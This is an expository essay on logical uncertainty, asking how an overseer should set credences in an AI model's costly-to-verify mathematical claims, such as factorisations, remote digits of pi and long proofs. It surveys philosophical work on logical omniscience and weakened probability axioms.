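# How an overseer should set credence in a model's logical and mathematical claims

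## Claims that can be checked, but at a cost

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Unlike someone wondering whether it will rain tomorrow, someone wondering whether a particular 21-digit number is prime has all the relevant information and lacks only the time or skill to work out the answer. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, saw no difference in kind between this and uncertainty about the world. In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he counted among uncertain things those that a computation or a deduction would settle, but "for which we are not willing or able to make the effort".

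Logical uncertainty becomes a practical problem when an overseer (a person, a group or a weaker AI system) must decide how far to believe an AI model's claim about a theorem, a computation or a program. Idrissi (2026), a working mathematician, describes how he does this in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself rather than treating the other models' agreement as decisive.

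Such reading takes time, and an overseer with many claims to judge cannot read everything. A claim is costly if a finite check would settle it but would take more resources than the overseer can routinely spend. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012) opens with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π, when computing the digit would cost more than the prize. It is sensible to bet without computing the digit, but it is hard to say at what odds.

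The question is pressing in late 2026 because models produce mathematics faster than people can read it. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers in a single day. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), writing afterward in *The Industrialization of Noise*, warn that releases on this scale will overwhelm human attention. Much of this mathematics will go unread for some time, and an overseer who wants to use any of it in the meantime must decide how much credence to give it.

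### Three example claims

The number 2^67 − 1 equals 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. The claim is that it factors as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The French friar Marin Mersenne mistakenly listed this number as prime in 1644 (Corry, *Hunting Prime Numbers*). In the 1870s Édouard Lucas devised a way to test whether a number is prime without looking for its factors. According to Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite, that is, products of smaller numbers. He was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which R. E. Powers, a railroad employee, found to be prime in 1911. A reader of Lucas's announcement could not have told the true claim from the false one without redoing the work.

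Frank Nelson Cole found the factors of 2^67 − 1 by hand. He first collected conditions that any factor must satisfy, each of which rules out about half the candidates, and searched the first sixteen million numbers without finding a factor. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, and arrived at 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², which gives the factors directly. Corry notes that the famous story that this took him "three years of Sundays" rests on one unreliable storyteller. According to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, a computer now needs a few seconds to find the factors. Even in 1903, anyone who doubted the result could check it by multiplying the two factors on paper, whereas checking Lucas's earlier claim that the number is composite would have taken much more work before Cole published them.

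Suppose a model outputs that the 10^15th decimal digit of π is 7. As of October 2026, the record listed in Yee's *y-cruncher*, a page about the program behind recent π computations, was 314 trillion digits. That computation took 110 days on a 384-core server. The 10^15th digit is about three times as far out, so the overseer would have to run a computation longer than the record one to confirm the claim.

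People who set such records do check them, but the time this takes varies widely. The rules for y-cruncher records normally require two runs with independent algorithms and matching digits, so checking takes about as long as computing. For example, 28 trillion digits of the square root of 2 took 19.4 days to compute and 19.0 days to verify. For π, a formula can produce distant base-16 digits without the earlier ones, and the holders of an earlier record of 300 trillion digits used it to verify 225 days of computing in about six hours. But this method compares the formula's output with the last base-16 digits of a completed run, and a bare claim about one decimal digit includes no such run. Errors in distant digits do occur. In 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks published π to 607 decimals, of which only the first 527 were correct (Samora, 2026, *The Afterlife of Pi*).

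For the last example, imagine that a model produces a 200-page proof of a conjecture that specialists have failed to settle. A similar real case is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August 2026, whose manuscript ran to 249 pages, according to Quartz (2026). Unlike that release, the imagined one comes without proofs that a computer can check, so somebody has to read it, and one bad step on any page can invalidate it. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review. Reading the proof is surely easier than finding it, but it still takes far more time than an overseer has for every claim.

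### Credence and the rules of probability

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One way to define the number is as a fair betting price. If an overseer's credence in a claim is 0.1, 10 cents is a fair price to the overseer for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. MacFie (2017) argues in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that this definition works as well for mathematical statements as for statements about the weather.

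The axioms of probability constrain credences in three ways. No credence is below 0 or above 1. A claim that is certain to be true has a credence of 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers a digit of π even further out, the 10^100th, which nobody has the means to compute, and gives each of the ten possible values a credence of about 1/10. These credences follow the rules of probability, so they add up to 1, and the credence that the digit is odd is 1/2. If the overseer then learns from a reliable source that the digit is odd, the credence in 7 becomes the credence in "7 and odd" divided by the credence in "odd", which is 0.1 / 0.5, or 1/5. The digit itself is fixed, and when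 Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in π. The 1/10 describes the reasoner's state of knowledge, and it seems a reasonable description.

Factoring allows a similar estimate. Among numbers near N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers the size of 2^67 − 1, that is about one in 46. Mersenne's number is more likely to be prime than most because of its special form, so the figure would need adjusting, but it is a starting point before any test. Cole went much further on evidence short of proof, before he had found a factor. He wrote that when repeated attempts to reduce a number's table of remainders to single primes fail, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite.

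The rule that a truth that is certain gets credence 1 is awkward to apply to a claim like "the 10^15th digit is 7", because it is unclear whether that claim, if true, counts as certain.

### What a check can settle

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the textbook definition of a proof in such a system: a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, as "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". A theorem is the last statement of a proof. Checking such a proof takes no insight, since a program can do it line by line.

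Mathematicians do not write proofs in strictly formal style, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to submit a paper written that way. An ordinary proof is a text from which a trained reader could, in principle, reconstruct the formal one, and filling the gaps is most of the work of checking it. Models and programs now write full formal proofs of hard theorems. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced in November 2026 by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the model Claude consists of a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of code.

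Multiplying two numbers or computing a digit of π is sure to end, and the result settles whether the claim is true. Reading a given proof is also sure to end, but it settles whether the proof is valid. If the overseer finds a fatal error on page 140, the conjecture is as open as it was before.

An open conjecture may have no finite check. One could search every possible proof, in order of length, for a proof of the conjecture or its negation. If the conjecture is decidable in the formal system, meaning that the system proves or refutes it, the search will eventually end, though nobody can say in advance when. Otherwise, the conjecture is independent of the axioms and the search runs forever. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent system with enough arithmetic and axioms that can be listed mechanically leaves some statements independent. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about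 the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the axioms that most mathematicians use.

Gödel also gave an example similar to the digit claim, which MacFie discusses. It states that for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. A counterexample would refute the statement in finite time, but no number of confirmed cases would prove it, and it may have no proof. Gödel held that its probability approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered at exactly which n the probability would pass 0.999. If the statement has neither a proof nor a refutation, a bet on it would also never be settled. MacFie therefore considers only problems where some procedure would reach an answer for every instance. The definition of a costly claim has the same restriction, so "This 200-page argument is a valid proof" qualifies, but "The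 conjecture is true" qualifies only if somebody can say what finite work would settle it.

### Four meanings of "the model is right"

An overseer who says "the model is probably right about this conjecture" could mean at least four things.

A model that offers a proof makes at least two claims. The simplest is that the statement is true. Another is that the argument is valid, so that each step follows from what came before. One of these can be true when the other is false, and this happens more often than one might expect. Lucas discovered a test for certain primes that uses the Fibonacci numbers, and offered several proofs of it in succession. According to Corry, each proof was mistaken in a different way. The test was correct, and Robert Carmichael proved it in 1913.

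A formal proof also raises the question of statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. Someone formalising "2^67 − 1 is composite" might write "there are whole numbers a and b whose product is 2^67 − 1". A proof checker will accept a one-line proof of that with a = 1, but the same proof would work for a prime. Loose statements are common in ordinary papers too. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 mathematical preprints from before August 2026. The search found a claim whose intent was clear but whose literal wording left a gap in about 28% of them, and a central claim that needed reworking in about 6%.

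Finally, "the model is right" can be a forecast that the model will succeed if it tries. Someone deciding whether to give the model the next problem needs this forecast, but a list of successes is not enough to make it. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent the same money on without solving them. The October release did include the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the success rate at 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and nearer 6% if only full solutions count.

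The credences can differ widely for the same piece of work. Suppose most specialists already believed the conjecture in the 200-page proof. The overseer gives 0.6 to the argument being valid, and thinks that if the argument fails, the conjecture is still true with probability 0.9. A valid argument from true axioms guarantees its conclusion, so the credence in the conjecture is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The model has also written the conjecture in a formal language, as a first step towards a machine check, and after one reading the overseer gives 0.8 to the translation being faithful. Before the work began, a fair credence that the model would solve a problem of this kind might have been 0.09. That last figure is the October rate and the others are invented, but the spread is realistic. An overseer who only needs the theorem to be true can use the 0.96, while one who wants to reuse the method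 on page 140 has only 0.6.

The score a credence receives depends on the same choice. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose someone in 1880 had put 0.9 on Lucas being right about his test. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if "right" means that the test works, but (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it means that his proof was valid. Neither score is much evidence about the forecaster, because calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, can only be measured over many claims.

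## Why standard probability theory requires certainty about every theorem

In standard probability theory, a claim counts as certain if it is true in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be. It rains tomorrow in some possible worlds but not in others, whereas the 10^15th digit of π is the same in all of them. The theory therefore requires full certainty about that digit, even if nobody has computed it. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this required certainty about every logical truth and every consequence of one's beliefs.

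### From the axioms to a digit of π

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) states the axioms of probability in a form that makes the requirement easy to see. In this form, every logical truth must get a credence of 1, and if two claims logically exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

Certainty about logical truths is thus an axiom. Certainty about consequences takes two steps to derive, where pr(X) stands for the credence in X:

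1. Suppose that P entails Q. Then P and not-Q exclude each other, so pr(P or not-Q) = pr(P) + pr(not-Q), and this sum is at most 1.
2. Since the credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, pr(not-Q) = 1 − pr(Q). Putting this into step 1 gives pr(P) ≤ pr(Q).

Standard probability theory requires a claim to get at least as much credence as any claim that entails it. If P entails Q, anyone who is certain of P must also be certain of Q. Two claims that entail each other must get equal credence.

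Let P consist of a definition of π and the arithmetic axioms needed to compute its digits. An overseer who knows some mathematics is certain of P. If the 10^15th digit is 7, P entails that it is 7, so the overseer's credence in 7 must be 1. If it is any other digit, P entails that it is not 7, so the credence must be 0. Either way, the probability axioms rule out the credence of 1/10 that seemed reasonable for an unknown digit. Assigning 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits violates the axioms only when combined with certainty about P.

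Hacking's 1967 paper makes this point with a bet on a remote digit, where the bettor would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory. Strictly speaking, the axioms require only the right credence, so someone who guessed the digit correctly and felt certain of the guess would also comply.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with ordinary judgements about what is reasonable. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem in the past, and notes that the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives a much smaller example, Peirce's law, which is the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". A student who has just learned to use truth tables can test the formula by filling in four rows, one for each combination of truth values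 of p and q. It seems reasonable for the student's confidence to rise as each row comes out true, but the axioms require a credence of 1 before the student fills in the first row.

### The Dutch book argument

Many philosophers accept the axioms anyway, largely because of two arguments. The older one comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and concerns bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together are sure to lose money. Pettigrew, who sets out the argument without endorsing it, identifies premises that come to this:

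1. Someone with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.
2. Credences are irrational if they commit a person to buying tickets that together lose money in every possible world, since refusing all the tickets would have been better in every world.
3. The worlds that count are the logically possible ones.

De Finetti proved that, given these worlds, the credences that allow a Dutch book are exactly those that break the axioms. Suppose an overseer gives 0.6 to both "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". For each claim, the overseer will pay 59 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. The two tickets cost $1.18 and exactly one pays out, so the overseer loses 18 cents whatever the digit is.

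The betting argument for omniscience works differently. Suppose the digit is 4 and the overseer gives 1/10 to each value. The overseer will pay 9 cents for a ticket on 7, which is sure to lose because the digit is 4 in every possible world. Buying tickets on all nine wrong digits loses 81 cents. If the digit is 7 instead, the overseer still has credence 0.9 in "not 7", so the overseer will pay 89 cents for a ticket on it and is sure to lose that money.

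However, a bookmaker who sells the overseer all ten tickets at 9 cents each takes in 90 cents and pays out a dollar. To be sure of a profit, the bookmaker has to leave out the winning ticket, which requires knowing the digit. Anyone who can add, including the overseer, can foresee the loss on "odd" and "even", but only someone who has done the computation can foresee the loss on 7.

For this reason Pettigrew rejects the third premise. He takes rationality to mean, roughly, doing the best one can with limited resources and a limited perspective, so a loss that a person cannot foresee from that perspective does not show that they are irrational. Following Hacking, he also counts logically impossible worlds that the person has not yet ruled out.

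### The accuracy argument

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce published an argument based on accuracy instead of money. In Pettigrew's version, a legitimate measure of inaccuracy must be continuous, add up over claims, and be strictly proper, which means that someone with credence p expects a lower inaccuracy score from reporting p than from reporting any other number. The Brier score meets all three conditions. It is strictly proper because, if the credence is p and the report is x, the expected score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to (x − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when x = p.

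The rest of the argument parallels the one about bets. Credences are irrational if some alternative set has a lower total score in every possible world, where "possible" again means logically possible. The overseer with 0.6 on "odd" and 0.6 on "even" scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever the digit is. Moving both credences to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case, so the overseer can see that this is an improvement without knowing the digit.

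Claims about a particular digit have the same truth values in every possible world, so only one world matters for scoring them. A credence of x scores (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false, so it scores 0 only when it equals the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). An overseer who gives 1/10 to each of the ten digits scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 in total, while the omniscient credences score 0. Any credence other than the truth value does worse in that world, and so counts as irrational.

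An overseer who gives each digit 1/10 fails this test, and so does one who picks a digit on a whim and gives it 0.9. An overseer who is certain of the right digit passes, even if it was a lucky guess. Dogramaci replies that an attitude can be accurate without being rational. For example, someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's theorem would be accurate in believing it, but not rational. He expects defenders of the argument to answer that the requirement applies only to ideally rational people.

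### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, gives that answer. He accepts that no human can be logically omniscient, since there are infinitely many logical truths and no limit on their complexity. But people can do better or worse by an ideal standard even if none of them can fully meet it. He therefore distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which allow for human limitations.

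In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, someone has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and must decide whether to bet a house against a nickel that the proof is correct. The bet is foolish by ordinary standards, because people make mistakes and anyone who kept making such bets would eventually lose the house. According to Smithies, however, taking the bet is the right response by ideal standards.

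Critics such as Richard Foley object that knowing every empirical fact is an ideal too, yet nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing what is in a locked box. Smithies borrows Christensen's reason for treating logic differently. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry, who does not know about the cub, also fails to conclude that Kelly is in danger. Kelly has reasoned badly, while Cherry merely lacks a fact. Removing every mistake of Kelly's kind would eventually produce logical omniscience, but not knowledge of every empirical fact.

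The example has some force for claims that take a lot of computation to check, because long computations consist of simple steps. If skipping any one step is irrational, it is hard to say where the overseer may stop when computing a digit of π. Dogramaci, who rejects the conclusion, describes the general form of this argument, which is that in first-order logic a chain of simple inferences leads from what one believes to each of its consequences.

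Pettigrew defends logical omniscience for a narrower class of agents, those with no limits on computation, processing or storage. He relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that one should pay for information whenever it is expected to improve one's decisions by more than it costs. Suppose someone can win a dollar by naming the right digit. A guess is worth 10 cents on average and a computed answer is worth a dollar, so computing the digit is worth up to 90 cents. An agent with unlimited computation should always compute the answer, and would end up logically omniscient. It would still have to spend resources to gather empirical evidence, which explains why nobody expects it to know everything. When a claim takes a lot of computation to check, the same reasoning often implies that the overseer should not compute it.

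Dogramaci finds two readings of "ideally rational" and thinks neither justifies requiring logical omniscience. On the first, a theory ignores limits on memory, time and speed, as a physics problem might ignore friction. This makes the theorist's work easier but gives no reason to believe any absurd results. On the second, an ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why this person would have a perfect memory or unlimited speed, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality.

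Dogramaci explains Kelly's failure with Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with pointless conclusions. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and that conclusion is one simple step away. Most logical consequences interest no one, so a rational person can ignore them. This point helps an overseer less, because the overseer has to judge the model's claim and cares whether it is true. It helps the overseer more that the digit is neither a simple consequence of what the overseer knows nor one the overseer recognises. But this doesn't explain why one may stop partway through a long series of simple steps. For that, Dogramaci relies on his view that rationality does not demand more computing power. He says he has no further argument for this view and is appealing to the reader's grasp of the concept of rationality.

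Even if Smithies is right about the ideal, it gives an overseer little guidance on what credence to assign. He imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods, all so complicated that he could do no better than chance at telling them apart. The ideal credence is 1 in each theorem and 0 in each falsehood, but he agrees that the reasonable credence for him is 0.5 in each. Raising some of them to 0.9 at random would bring a few closer to the ideal, but it would still be bad reasoning. Smithies concludes that people approach the ideal by reasoning better, however far their credences are from the truth. *What second best epistemology could be* (2026) similarly argues that "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous, and examines when getting closer to an ideal is beneficial. An overseer who has reasoned fairly well about a claim still needs to know whether that reasoning supports a credence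 of 0.6 or 0.95.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that logical omniscience is not a requirement even on ideal reasoners. The argument uses a case adapted from Christensen. Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes down a flawless proof of a logical truth L. She then learns that somebody has slipped her a drug that has probably impaired her reasoning without her noticing. If she stays certain of L, she treats this evidence as misleading, but she has no independent reason to think she is immune to the drug. So it seems she should become less confident in L.

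Skipper claims that this holds even if Dr. Smart never makes mistakes. Whether a person reasons reliably is an empirical question that perfect logic does not answer. An infallible reasoner can have good but misleading evidence that she is fallible. If she follows that evidence, she cannot remain certain of every logical truth.

Smithies agrees about ordinary people but not about ideal reasoners. On his view, an ideal Dr. Smart should doubt her proof but remain certain of L, because the logical truth itself justifies her certainty. Skipper objects that she would then have to think she had probably made a mistake and reached the truth by luck. One such case may be tolerable, but over many proofs she would have to believe in increasingly unlikely luck. If flawed proofs led to true conclusions half the time, ten in a row would all do so only about once in a thousand tries. Skipper grants that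 some philosophers will not share the intuition that believing in such luck is irrational.

Christensen responds that the ideals of rationality can conflict. Dr. Smart should respect logic, follow her evidence, and keep her beliefs in line with what she thinks of her own reliability, but she cannot do all three. Skipper objects that Christensen does not say which ideal should give way, when it seems clear that certainty about L should. Skipper seems right, at least for oversight. An overseer who has read a 200-page proof without finding an error, and then learns that several proofs approved in the same way contained errors, has a clear reason to lower their credence in this one, but the axioms do not allow this if the theorem is true.

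### Missing information and missing access

Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, thinks that much of this discussion overlooks how logical ignorance arises. Some apparent cases are ignorance about words. A person who wonders whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means. In the hard cases, the person has all the information but cannot access it in a usable form. Schwarz might, for example, make a chess move without noticing that it allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the mate to him move by move without telling him anything new, because he already knew where each piece could go and had only failed to combine those facts.

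This makes him doubt theories that represent such a mistake as credence in an impossible world where the move is safe. He asks what that world would be like, and whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move there. He finds it more promising to picture the mind as holding information in separate fragments. But the fragment models he knows do not explain why people can often combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) argues that a strategy combining fragments with ignorance about words also fails.

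The distant digit of π is a hard case in Schwarz's sense. The definition of π already fixes the digit, and the overseer knows the definition. A model that outputs the digit gives the overseer access to what a long enough computation would have extracted from that definition. Standard probability theory assumes that the overseer had this access from the start, so it cannot represent what the model provides.

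The same gap appears when one tries to calculate what the model's testimony is worth. Let H be "the digit is 7" and E be "the model outputs 7". Bayes' rule gives the credence in H after learning E:

pr(H given E) = pr(E given H) × pr(H) / pr(E)

Suppose the overseer starts with a credence of 1/10 in each digit and thinks that the model outputs the right digit 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Then pr(E), the probability that the model outputs 7, is 0.1, and seeing that output raises the credence in 7 to 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.9. This seems a sensible use of the model, but the axioms require the overseer to start with a credence of 0 or 1 in each digit. The formula leaves either credence unchanged, even if the model is right 99.99% of the time.

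If the digit is not 7, even the model's reliability on this claim is undefined in the theory. That reliability is the probability that the model outputs 7 (E) given that the digit is 7 (H), which is pr(H and E) divided by pr(H), and pr(H) is 0. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* traces the difficulty to Bayesian reasoning in general, which requires one to know what a hypothesis implies before judging how probable some evidence is on it.

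A standard safeguard keeps credences in empirical claims responsive to evidence. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes David Lewis's requirement that a reasonable person start with some credence in every proposition except the one that is true in no possible world. Lewis warned that without this, the person would refuse to believe some things whatever the evidence. In the standard theory, however, a false claim about a digit of π is true in no possible world, so the requirement does not cover it. An overseer can learn empirically that the model was right about 90 of its last 100 digits, but the axioms give no way to apply that record to the next digit.

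## Coherence rules for reasoners who cannot see every consequence

To apply the model's record to the next digit, an overseer has to start with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. Several philosophers have weakened the probability axioms to permit this, but they disagree about how much of the axioms to keep. One case is enough to compare their proposals. The overseer is certain of arithmetic and the definition of π but has not computed the 10^15th digit. The overseer then learns that a model they expect to be right 90% of the time outputs 7.

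A good set of rules would let the overseer give each digit a credence of 0.1 at first and raise 7 to 0.9 after hearing the model's answer. It would also rule out giving 7 a credence of 0.9 on a whim, before hearing anything. Permitting the sensible credences is easy, but excluding the arbitrary one is much harder.

### Possible for all one knows

Hacking's repair replaces what is logically possible with what is possible for a particular person. A claim is personally possible for anyone who does not know that it is false. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, paraphrases the resulting rules roughly as follows:

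1. Anyone who knows that a claim is true should give it a credence of 1.
2. Anyone who knows that two claims exclude each other should give "one or the other" the sum of their credences.

These coherence rules are the standard probability axioms with the word "knows" added. The overseer knows that the digit has exactly one value from 0 to 9, so the ten credences must add up to 1. They do not know which value is correct, so a credence of 0.1 in each is acceptable.

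Hacking's notion of knowledge was very weak. Even a one-step consequence of what a person knows need not count as known, because he feared that any such requirement would lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Skipper and Bjerring object in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that his rules then excuse every mistake a person has failed to notice. Hacking's answer to this worry was that a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor can still exploit careless credences. But Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985 that if the bettor is unaware of an inconsistency, an equally informed bookmaker is too.

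Pettigrew develops the idea using worlds. A world makes each claim either true or false, and it may be logically impossible. People rule out worlds by observation, reasoning or testimony. Their credences must then be a weighted average of the truth values (1 or 0) in the remaining worlds, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

He illustrates this with three claims, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". Someone who has not noticed what C means has eight worlds left and may hold any credences, even a lower one for C than for A. Once the person sees what C means, only four worlds remain, and the credence in C must be at least as high as each of the credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If the person also learns that A and B exclude each other, it must equal their sum. In the digit example, an overseer who did not know that a decimal place holds exactly one digit would have 2^10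 = 1,024 worlds to consider. An overseer who does know this has only ten, and can assign them any non-negative credences that add up to 1.

Pettigrew also has a rule for learning a logical fact, which he calls superconditioning. The person finds weights that average out to their present credences, removes the worlds that the new fact rules out, and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1. His numbers can be put on an earlier example. Suppose that a reader in the 1870s has heard of Lucas's test but has seen no proof that it works. The reader gives 1/4 to "2^67 − 1 has a factor between 1 and 200 million", 2/3 to "2^67 − 1 passes the test", and 3/4 to at least one of these being true. Only one set of weights fits:

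| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | ruled out |
| Only the factor claim true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only the test claim true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The reader then sees a proof that only primes pass the test, so the number cannot both have the factor and pass. Ruling out that case lowers the credence in the factor from 1/4 to 1/10 and the credence in passing the test from 2/3 to 3/5, a change that standard probability theory does not allow.

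To account for the model's answer, each world must specify both the digit and the output, which makes 100 worlds. The output 7 rules out the 90 worlds with a different output. If the overseer already thought that the model was 90% reliable on every digit, the credence in 7 rises to 0.9, as Bayes' rule implies. But Pettigrew's rule permits an overseer with no prior view of the model to weight the remaining 10 worlds differently. Putting all the weight on the world where the digit is 7 makes the new credence in 7 equal to 1, while putting it all on the world where the digit is 4 makes that credence 0.

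The overseer's credence also depends on what the model's answer rules out. Pettigrew says that testimony, such as being told who won the 2019 Rugby World Cup, can rule out worlds. He suggests, without relying on it, that a person has ruled out a world if a reliable process excludes it, where a reliable process is one whose results tend to include the actual world. A model that is right 90% of the time might well count as reliable in this sense. The overseer would then have to be certain of the model's answer, and no later evidence against the model could lower that credence. The overseer would be safer treating the answer as ruling out only the worlds in which the model gave a different answer.

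### Entailments as separate claims

Daniel Garber's 1983 repair came from a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But under Bayes' rule, evidence that a person is already certain of cannot raise their credence in anything. Garber proposed that the support came from discovering that the theory entails the anomaly. To represent such discoveries, he treated "A entails B" as a sentence with no internal structure, which can have any credence. To preserve some of its meaning, he required that a person give no credence to A and "A entails B" both being true while B is false.

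Let P again be the definition of π plus the arithmetic needed to compute its digits. On Garber's approach, the overseer can be certain of P and still give 0.1 to "P entails that the digit is 7" and 0.1 to the same sentence for each of the other nine digits. By the added rule, the credence in each digit must be at least 0.1, and since the ten credences add up to 1, each is exactly 0.1. After the model outputs 7, the overseer raises the credence in "P entails that the digit is 7" to 0.9, so the credence in 7 must rise to at least 0.9. This seems a good description of what the overseer learns, because the model's output gives information about what follows from P, not about P itself.

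However, Garber kept the standard axioms for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". These axioms require certainty in every such sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its parts, and Eells objected that some of these sentences are far too complex for anyone to be certain of. His objection applies directly to computations. Chips multiply numbers using circuits that correspond to formulas of this kind, so "no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 2^89 − 1" can be written as one long formula about the binary digits of the two numbers. Since 2^89 − 1 is prime, the formula is true whatever those digits are, and Garber's rules require a credence of 1 in it, even from Lucas, who thought the number was composite. An overseer following Garber could doubt that the number is prime when the claim is in ordinary notation, but would have to be certain of the same claim written as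 this formula.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only over a limited set of sentences. A chain of reasoning then constrains a person only if the set includes its intermediate steps. For the overseer, the set might contain the ten claims about the digit, their combinations, and the model's possible answers. It would not contain the lines of a computation of π, so the overseer can coherently remain uncertain about the digit and use Bayes' rule when the model answers. An overseer who started on the computation would add its lines to the set one by one.

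This avoids the problem with circuits as long as the set leaves out the steps of the proof. But it's not clear what should determine the set. Skipper and Bjerring complain that people are not omniscient because they have limited resources for reasoning, and that Garber's special language misses this. Gaifman's set seems to miss it too. An overseer could understand any line in the computation of π, but does not have time to go through them all.

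### Measuring the incoherence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane took a different approach in 2012. They kept the ordinary axioms of probability as the standard, accepted that people fall short of it, and measured by how much. Their measure, which comes from the Dutch book argument, compares the amount a person is sure to lose on a set of bets with the size of the bets. One version divides the sure loss by the total that all the tickets would pay if they won, and takes the highest ratio that any set of bets can produce.

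The earlier overseer, with credence 0.6 in both "odd" and "even", loses 20 cents if it buys a $1 ticket on each at the prices it considers fair. The stakes total $2, so its incoherence is 0.1. With a credence of 0.51 in each, the loss is 2 cents and the incoherence is 0.01. This measure is useful when the overseer is a group that pools credences from several people, because the combined numbers will rarely be perfectly consistent. The group can find the worst inconsistencies and fix those first.

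The measure is much less useful for the digit itself. If the digit is 4, an overseer with 0.1 on each digit would pay 90 cents for a ticket on "not 4", which is sure to lose, so the incoherence is 0.9. Someone who gave 0.9 to 7 on a whim and split the rest evenly would pay almost 99 cents for the same ticket, for an incoherence of about 0.99. But if the digit is 7, that person's incoherence is only 0.1, while the cautious overseer's is still 0.9. When incoherence is measured against every mathematical truth, it is just distance from the right answer, so the overseer would have to know the digit to calculate it.

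### Why obvious steps are not a stopping point

A natural compromise would be to require people to respect obvious entailments and excuse them from the rest. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this cannot work with a single set of credences. Let A₁ obviously entail A₂, A₂ obviously entail A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Respecting each step means that the credences never fall along the chain:

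pr(A₁) ≤ pr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ pr(Aₙ)

Suppose a chain of simple entailments leads from A₁ to Aₙ, and an overseer never gives a statement less credence than the one before it. Then pr(A₁) ≤ pr(Aₙ), even if nobody could see that A₁ entails Aₙ. Computing a digit of π is a chain of this kind, so an overseer who is certain of the definition of π and respects every step must be certain of the digit. Skipper and Bjerring give a matching argument about impossible worlds. If a world contains A but lacks a remote consequence of A, it must violate at least one of the simple steps between them. Excluding worlds that violate simple steps therefore excludes every world that contains A but lacks the consequence.

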